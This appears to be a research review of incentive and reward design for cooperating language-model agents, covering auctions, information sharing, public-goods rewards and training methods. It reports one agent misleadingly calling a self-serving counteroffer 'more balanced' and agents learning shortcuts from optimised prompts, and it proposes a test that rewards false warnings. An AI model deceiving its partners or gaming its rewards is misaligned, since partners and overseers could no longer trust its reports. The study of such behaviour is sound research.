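In an auction with several buyers and sellers, revealing exact values instead of rankings lowered Opus 5.5's joint gains from 94.6 to 64.1 percent. Sellers demanded more and buyers offered less, so some trades that would have benefited both sides didn't happen. The experimenters chose what to reveal, so the results don't measure the agents' honesty, but they show that a designer should align the agents' goals before rewarding them for revealing more.

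Some agents also made misleading claims during negotiations. GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised its own share of the gains from 26.7 to 93.3 percent. Its partner objected, and they reached a more even agreement. The partner could check this claim, which a teammate can't always do when the information is private.

### Stated payoffs and training rewards

Theorems about truthful reporting assume that agents maximise their rewards. When a prompt states a payoff, a model may adopt it as a goal, but it may also follow another instruction or a habit from earlier training. Fable queried at a loss and o3 bargained, departing in opposite directions from what the prompt rewarded or requested. Neither behaviour contradicts the theorems, because neither agent was maximising the relevant payoff.

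Training changes how an agent behaves even if the agent doesn't know how the designer calculates its reward, so it may work on models that ignore a stated bonus. But the agent learns only from the situations it meets in training, and it may learn a shortcut, as happened with the prompts GEPA produced. GEPA and CREDIT fall between the two approaches because they use scores to improve the instructions but leave the model unchanged.

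Malenfant also trained the models, though not on the game's payoffs. Training them to imitate scripted examples of querying and warning raised SmolLM3-3B's team success from 0.9 to 64.7 percent. Another method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, gave 85 percent of its reward for choosing the action the designer wanted. "Leave-one-out" here refers to comparing an answer with other answers to the same prompt, not to measuring what the team would lose without an agent. These results show that a small model can learn to gather and share information, but not that marginal credit would lead it to do so.

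In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained on a reward based on economic models of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Three language models answer a question in turn, each seeing earlier answers, and the last answer counts as the team's. Agent *i*'s reward is

Rᵢ = −costᵢ + (ρ/n)C − penalty + γ(cᵢ/B)C

Here *C* is the score of the final answer, *cᵢ* is the score of the agent's own answer, *n* is the number of agents and *B* is the pass mark. *ρ* sets the size of the shared reward and *γ* the size of the bonus. The penalty applies only if the team falls short of the pass mark. Liang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the only equilibrium is for every agent to contribute if the rewards and penalties are large enough.

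Each agent had a separately trained policy that adjusted how its language model generated answers. In one arrangement, the scheme raised accuracy on school maths problems from 79 to 93 percent and on general-knowledge questions from 72 to 78 percent. The experiment only compared results with and without the whole scheme, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary shared reward would have worked as well.

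The bonus multiplies an agent's own score by the team's, so it can discourage the agent from helping its teammates. Suppose the pass mark and *γ* are both 1. An agent can write a polished answer that scores 0.9 and leads to a team score of 0.7, or a rough hint that scores 0.3 and leads to a team score of 0.9. The bonus is 0.63 for the polished answer and 0.27 for the hint. A difference reward would favour the hint. The agents all see the same question, so the experiment tests effort and answer quality but not honesty about private information.

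*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* bears more directly on private information. Each agent saw only part of a table of ratings and could earn rewards for helpful messages that requested or shared facts. The researchers calculated these rewards from the table and a record of who knew what, without using another model to judge the messages. After training, agents shared more of their private information and made better use of what their teammates told them. This is evidence that training rewards can reduce withholding when the designer can calculate what each fact is worth.

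None of these experiments gave agents both marginal credit and a reason to lie. A small change to Malenfant's test with a scripted partner could combine the two. The experimenter would let the agent learn about the hazard without a penalty, offer it a bonus for a false warning, and vary its share of the credit for team success. If a false warning always makes the team fail, an agent with a 45 percent share should report truthfully until the bonus exceeds 0.45. Running the test once with payoffs stated in a prompt and once with training rewards would show whether both kinds of incentive produce the same switch from truthful to false reports.
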